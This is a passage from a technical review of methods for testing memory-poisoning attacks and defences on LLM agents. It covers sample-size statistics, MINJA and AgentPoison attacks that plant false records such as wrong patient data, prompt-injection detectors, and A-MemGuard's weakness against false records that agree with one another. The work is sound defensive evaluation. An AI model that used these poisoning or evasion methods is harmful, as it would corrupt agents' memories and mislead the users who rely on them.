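With few clusters, even a consistent result provides limited evidence. Spencer's longer histories cover six users. If two systems were equally good, the chance that the same one would score higher for all six users is 2 in 64, so a test by user can't give a p-value below 0.031. At week 9, the layered system scored higher than full history for five of the six users under Sonnet's marks, which gave a p-value of 0.063. The test on individual answers gave 0.039.

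Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. If a test has $n$ independent questions and runs each one $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

Running each question more times reduces the variance caused by the model's randomness, but only adding questions reduces the variance caused by differences between questions. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, three runs per question reduce the total variance as much as having 1.8 times as many questions, and even unlimited runs only match having three times as many. The tester should average the runs for each question before calculating the standard error. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise, because this can change the behaviour the test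 is meant to measure.

### How many cases a 10-point difference needs

Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of cases without a defence, and a tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. The agent faces the same cases with and without the defence, once each. Let $\delta$ be the difference, here 0.10, and $d$ the share of cases in which the two outcomes differ. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Miller's formula becomes

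$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the defence stops the attack in 15% of cases but lets it succeed in another 5% where it would otherwise fail, then $d = 0.20$ and the test needs 150 cases. If the outcomes with and without the defence are unrelated, $d = 0.38$ and it needs 291. By the same formula, if outcomes differ on 30% of 47 rows, the true gap has to be about 21 percentage points for the test to be likely to detect it.

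These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, at random, the measured difference shrinks to 9 points and more pairs of outcomes differ, so the test needs 242 cases instead of 150. If the test scores only eligible questions, as *MemForm* does, the tester also has to start with more questions. At the 57% coverage that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had on free-form answers, finding 150 eligible questions would require starting with about 262.

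Clustering raises the number of cases needed again. If each trajectory contains $m$ cases whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester has to multiply the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3 and a perfect judge, a test with five cases per trajectory needs 330 cases in 66 trajectories. A test with 20 cases per trajectory needs 1,000 cases and still needs 50 trajectories.

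## When an agent or a defence only looks robust

A large enough test can measure precisely how often an attack works, but not why the other attempts failed. Apparent robustness is a low attack success rate with a cause other than resistance. An assistant with an empty memory store will never follow the false invoicing preference, and neither will one that has lost its connection to the mail server. Neither has recognised the attack, and both may become vulnerable once repaired.

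| Cause of the low attack rate | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent stores little | Ask it to remember honest facts, and count how many it can use later |
| The agent never retrieves the planted record | Put an honest record with similar wording in the same place, and count how often it comes back |
| The agent can't carry out the hostile task | Have the user openly request the same action |
| The tester used attacks written for another system | Prepare attacks for this system, with equal effort for every system in the comparison |

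The check on storage can reverse the verdict on a defence. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared seven defences, including their own, on MPBench. They loaded all the cases into one store and counted an attack as successful if a later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. With TMA-NM, which judges records by their origin, 0.5% to 2.7% of attacks succeeded across four models, compared with 11% to 50% without a defence. But agents with TMA-NM recalled only 2% to 10% of what users had explicitly asked them to keep, compared with 72% to 80% without a defence.

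With SAFE-Mem, attack rates were nearly as low (1.5% to 6.2%) and recall was 83% to 86%, so a defence can block these attacks without refusing almost everything. Some of its advantage in recall may come from extra text, since it gave the model four passages as well as four records, while the other defences gave it only four records. TMA-NM's accuracy on LoCoMo was within 0.1 points of the undefended agent's, so a tester who used only LoCoMo to measure harmless use would have found almost no loss of accuracy.

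A defence can also switch from storing nothing to storing attacks when the model changes. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that gives each candidate record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter let in no attacks, but only because it rejected all 23 candidates. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of the 82 were attacks.

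The way an agent retrieves memories can also make it look more robust than it is. OpenClaw's rates on MPBench are low partly because it reads old records only when it searches for them. If a developer made it load its memory automatically, as HERMES does, it might lose much of its apparent robustness.

Lack of ability matters most with small models. Dong and colleagues tried their MINJA attack on models as small as Llama-2-7B and concluded that security results mean little for a model that can't do the basic task. The eligibility rule in *MemForm* excludes failures caused by lack of ability, and an open request from the user reveals them directly.

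### Full and empty stores

MINJA, the attack by one user of a shared agent on another, worked on 57% of victims' queries about one set of patient records. Sunil and colleagues repeated it on a medical agent, with and without legitimate records already in the store. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Dong and colleagues, patient records | Sunil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B |
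| Pairs of victim and substitute patient | 9 | 1 |
| Attack queries per pair | 15 | 2 or 4 |
| Legitimate records at the start | 4 | 0 or 6 |
| Other users' queries | 50, none about the victim | None |
| Records retrieved | 4 | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Search method | Similarity of embeddings | Edit distance |

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. In the re-test, two of the six legitimate records answered other questions about the victim, and four were general medical queries. Sunil and colleagues then asked how long the victim's last intensive-care stay was, and repeated the attack with 50 differently worded prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led the agent to use the wrong patient's data.

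| Legitimate records | Attack queries | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 27 |

Six legitimate records nearly eliminated the attack, but it regained much of its success when the agent retrieved more records. If each run started afresh, the store in the last row held only ten records, six legitimate and four from the attacker, so the search returned all of them. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack then worked 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the agent received only the attacker's records. The legitimate records therefore seem to have influenced the model somewhat even when the planted ones were also retrieved. The much larger fall, to 6% or 7%, required the search to leave out the planted records.

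Dong and colleagues tested imperfect retrieval in another way, by adding random noise to the embeddings in their shopping agent. Attack success fell only from 97.8% to 95.6%. They also tried six embedding models with the medical agent and found similar results with each. But noise can only cause the agent to retrieve records that are already in the store. Since none of the ordinary queries mentioned the victim's product, the store held few relevant records that could displace the planted ones.

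The two studies therefore disagree mainly because of what the store already holds about the victim. In the original tests, the attacker supplied all 15 of the new queries that named the victim. In the re-test, the attacker supplied two of the four records that named the victim, or four of six. The total number of records has a less consistent effect. Quadrupling the number of ordinary queries more than halved MINJA's success on one set of patient records, but lowered it only from 96% to 89% on another set, where the attack substituted one medicine for another.

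Sunil and colleagues argue that an attack would be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records. Their result supports this for a patient with a long history in the agent's memory. But a new patient may have no legitimate records there, even if the memory holds many about other people. A better test would separately vary the number of legitimate records about the victim, the number about everyone else, and the number of records from the attacker.

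The re-test also covers only one pair of patients and one question. Some of its percentages, such as 6.67%, can't be shares of 50 runs, so the number of runs is unclear. Llama's memory was empty at the start of each baseline attack but accumulated queries in the other condition, so the six records may not be the only cause of the fall to zero. The paper also appears to use "injection success" in two senses. It explains GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 27% as a failure to retrieve the planted records, but treats Llama's figure of nearly 100% as the share of planted records that entered the store.

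### Attacks that do not respond to the defence

A fixed attack is one the tester chose without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, as a real attacker who knew about it would. Let $s(a,D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$, let $F$ be the attacks in the test, and let $A$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows. Then

$$\max_{a \in F} s(a,D) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a,D)$$

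because $F$ is part of $A$. A fixed test measures the left side, while the defence's safety against a determined attacker depends on the right. The distance between them is unknown. If two defences each let through 5% of the same fixed attacks, one might let through 8% after the attacker adapts and the other 60%. In *MemoryDojo*, for example, payloads revised for each memory system roughly tripled later-task success against Letta but hardly changed it against Graphiti.

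A defence fitted to known attacks can fail even against another fixed attack. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen queries with a prompt that described the attack on their medical agent. GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attack queries against that agent, but none of the 225 against the shopping and question-answering agents. When told more generally to flag any potential risk, it caught 82 of the 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one set of patient records.

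If an adaptive test fails to break a defence, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so the result is only a lower bound on the worst case. A report should state what the tester knew about the defence, how many attempts they made and when they stopped. Every system in a comparison needs the same attack budget, and the tester should prepare the attacks on different tasks from those used for the final score.

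Zhao and colleagues used only fixed attacks, and SAFE-Mem's low rates on MPBench also come from attacks that nobody had adapted to it. Both results show progress against known attacks, but not how well the defence would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### Detectors for a different kind of attack

Many teams would try to protect a memory store with a detector built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these on MPBench: PIGuard, DataFilter, CommandSans and PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters. They then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The true positive rate is the share of attacks a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The last two columns show strong-signal and weak-signal attacks separately, and all figures are percentages.

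| Detector | True positives | False positives | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7 | 5.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0 | 8.7 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6 | 2.7 | 74.5 | 42.3 |
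| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |

The original CommandSans did little better than flagging inputs at random, and DataFilter did worse, flagging harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor had the best balance of true and false positives, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. A tester who used only payloads with obvious instructions would have reported that PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks.

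Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh for CommandSans, which caught more attacks while its false positive rate fell from 45% to under 9%. After retraining, PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and it raised far more false alarms. PromptArmor got worse on both main measures.

All of these figures describe inputs rather than what ends up in the store. OpenClaw saved only 8% of MPBench's false facts even without a detector, so a detector that caught half of those facts would prevent few successful writes. Running the agent with and without the detector would show how many writes the detector prevents.

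### What false alarms cost

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false positive rate can remove far more honest records than planted ones. Suppose an assistant considers 10,000 records in a year, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest records:

| | Considered | Rejected | Left in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest records | 9,990 | 500 | 9,490 |
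| Planted records | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Only 8 of the 508 rejected records are attacks, or 1.6%. In general, if attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the records, the detector's true positive rate is $t$ and its false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\Pr[\text{attack} \mid \text{rejected}] = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, the user loses about 62 honest records for each attack stopped. At the same rate of attacks, the original PIGuard would reject about 9 honest records for each attack it caught, PromptArmor about 15, and the retrained PIGuard about 112. Retraining made PIGuard better at catching attacks, but a user who rarely meets one would lose many more honest records for each attack caught. That loss may still be acceptable if the records are trivial and the attack would empty a bank account. Holding rejected records for review would do less damage than deleting them.

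Losses add up when an answer needs several records. If a filter drops 5% of retrieved records at random, a question that depends on three of them will lose at least one 14% of the time.

Bhowmik tested four defences without an attack and detected no loss of accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The test used the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations and ran 255 questions three times. The same small Gemini model extracted memories, answered questions and ran the two defences that need a language model.

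Two of the four defences never acted. One searched for a few typical attack phrases, which the conversations didn't contain. The other blocked text from outside sources, but LoCoMo doesn't label sources, so it treated everything as the user's own words. Neither defence did any harm here, but that doesn't show what they would do to an inbox full of emails.

A third defence screened each turn before the agent stored it and blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes which memories the system later extracts. Even the source check, which blocked nothing, coincided with a nine-point change in one conversation.

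The remaining defence judged each memory after retrieval, without seeing the question or the original conversation. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 dropped memories found good grounds for removing only two. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent answered correctly without the defence but not with it. Accuracy barely changed because the agent could usually answer without the missing memory. It might fall more for a user with fewer records on a subject.

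In an earlier version of the study, this defence seemed to lower accuracy by 4.4 points. But the defended and undefended agents had answered with different models. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance. False alarms can do much more harm in agents that use tools. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo test in which a prompt injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

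### A-MemGuard's changing results

A-MemGuard has been through more independent tests than most memory defences, with very different results. For each question, it retrieves several records, has the model reason from each one separately, and drops any record whose reasoning departs from the rest. It keeps the rejected reasoning as a lesson and consults similar lessons before the agent acts. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a small part of the store is malicious.

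The abstract reports a cut in attack success of over 95%. This matches the results for the retrieval stage of AgentPoison attacks on a medical agent, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End to end, the rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method, so the "over 95%" figure is a poor guide to how often the agent still did harm. The reported percentages suggest a test of 47 questions, in which case 36% would be 17 successful attacks.

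The next table gives attack rates from several studies. The studies count different events, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Test | What counts as success | Without A-MemGuard (%) | With A-MemGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, medical agent | End-to-end attack | 100 | 6 to 36 |
| Wei and colleagues, general-knowledge reasoning | End-to-end attack | 28 to 54 | 18 to 43 |
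| Wei and colleagues, MINJA on exam questions | Final attack success | 66 to 67 | 23 to 26 |
| Li, Kang and colleagues, MPBench | Answer endorses or acts on the planted memory | 11 to 50 | 7 to 41 |
| *MemForm*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacker's answer on eligible questions | 59 | 51 |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentPoison | Manager selects a poisoned record | 0 | 42 |

The choice of model can't explain the whole difference. Both Wei and colleagues and Li, Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini. On the medical agent, A-MemGuard cut the end-to-end attack rate from 100% to 36% or 13%, depending on the search method. On MPBench, the rate fell only from 50% to 41%.

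A more likely reason is that A-MemGuard needs several honest records that support the same line of reasoning. The medical agent's store holds worked examples of similar tasks, so a planted example stands out. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of records this agent retrieved from two to eight, end-to-end attack success fell from 42% to 4%. MPBench includes many planted facts and preferences that no honest record contradicts, so the defence has less to compare them with.

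The same weakness can affect legitimate facts. Suppose only one record names the hall where Orla's choir rehearses, and the other retrieved records concern her brother's choir or her journey to the hall. A consensus check might drop the useful record because it doesn't match the others. This could explain why Li, Kang and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on LoCoMo, from 50% to 20% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 44% to 20% with Qwen3.8-Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the loss also depends on the model.

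In the original paper, A-MemGuard had the highest accuracy of the four defences on harmless tasks in every comparison. Compared with no defence, it lost up to 12 points on the medical tasks and gained up to 14 on general-knowledge reasoning. Those tests include no long personal conversations like LoCoMo's, so they could not have revealed its losses on LoCoMo.

Agreement between records is also a poor sign of truth when the false records agree with one another. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails against one that targets its reliance on consensus. Li, Wang and colleagues found in their shared-memory benchmark that A-MemGuard's check accepts false claims if the cited sources support them.

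The increase from 0% to 42% in Zhao and colleagues' AgentPoison test could also come from a difference in storage policy, because A-MemGuard stores every turn while the undefended manager stores turns selectively. Running A-MemGuard's store with the filter switched off would show how many poisoned records the filter removes.

A direct test of the consensus explanation would use one planted record and vary the number of genuine records on the same subject from none to ten. A matching set of runs would replace the planted record with a true one that no other record supports. If the explanation is right, A-MemGuard will block the planted record more often as genuine records accumulate, but it will also block the unsupported true record more often.
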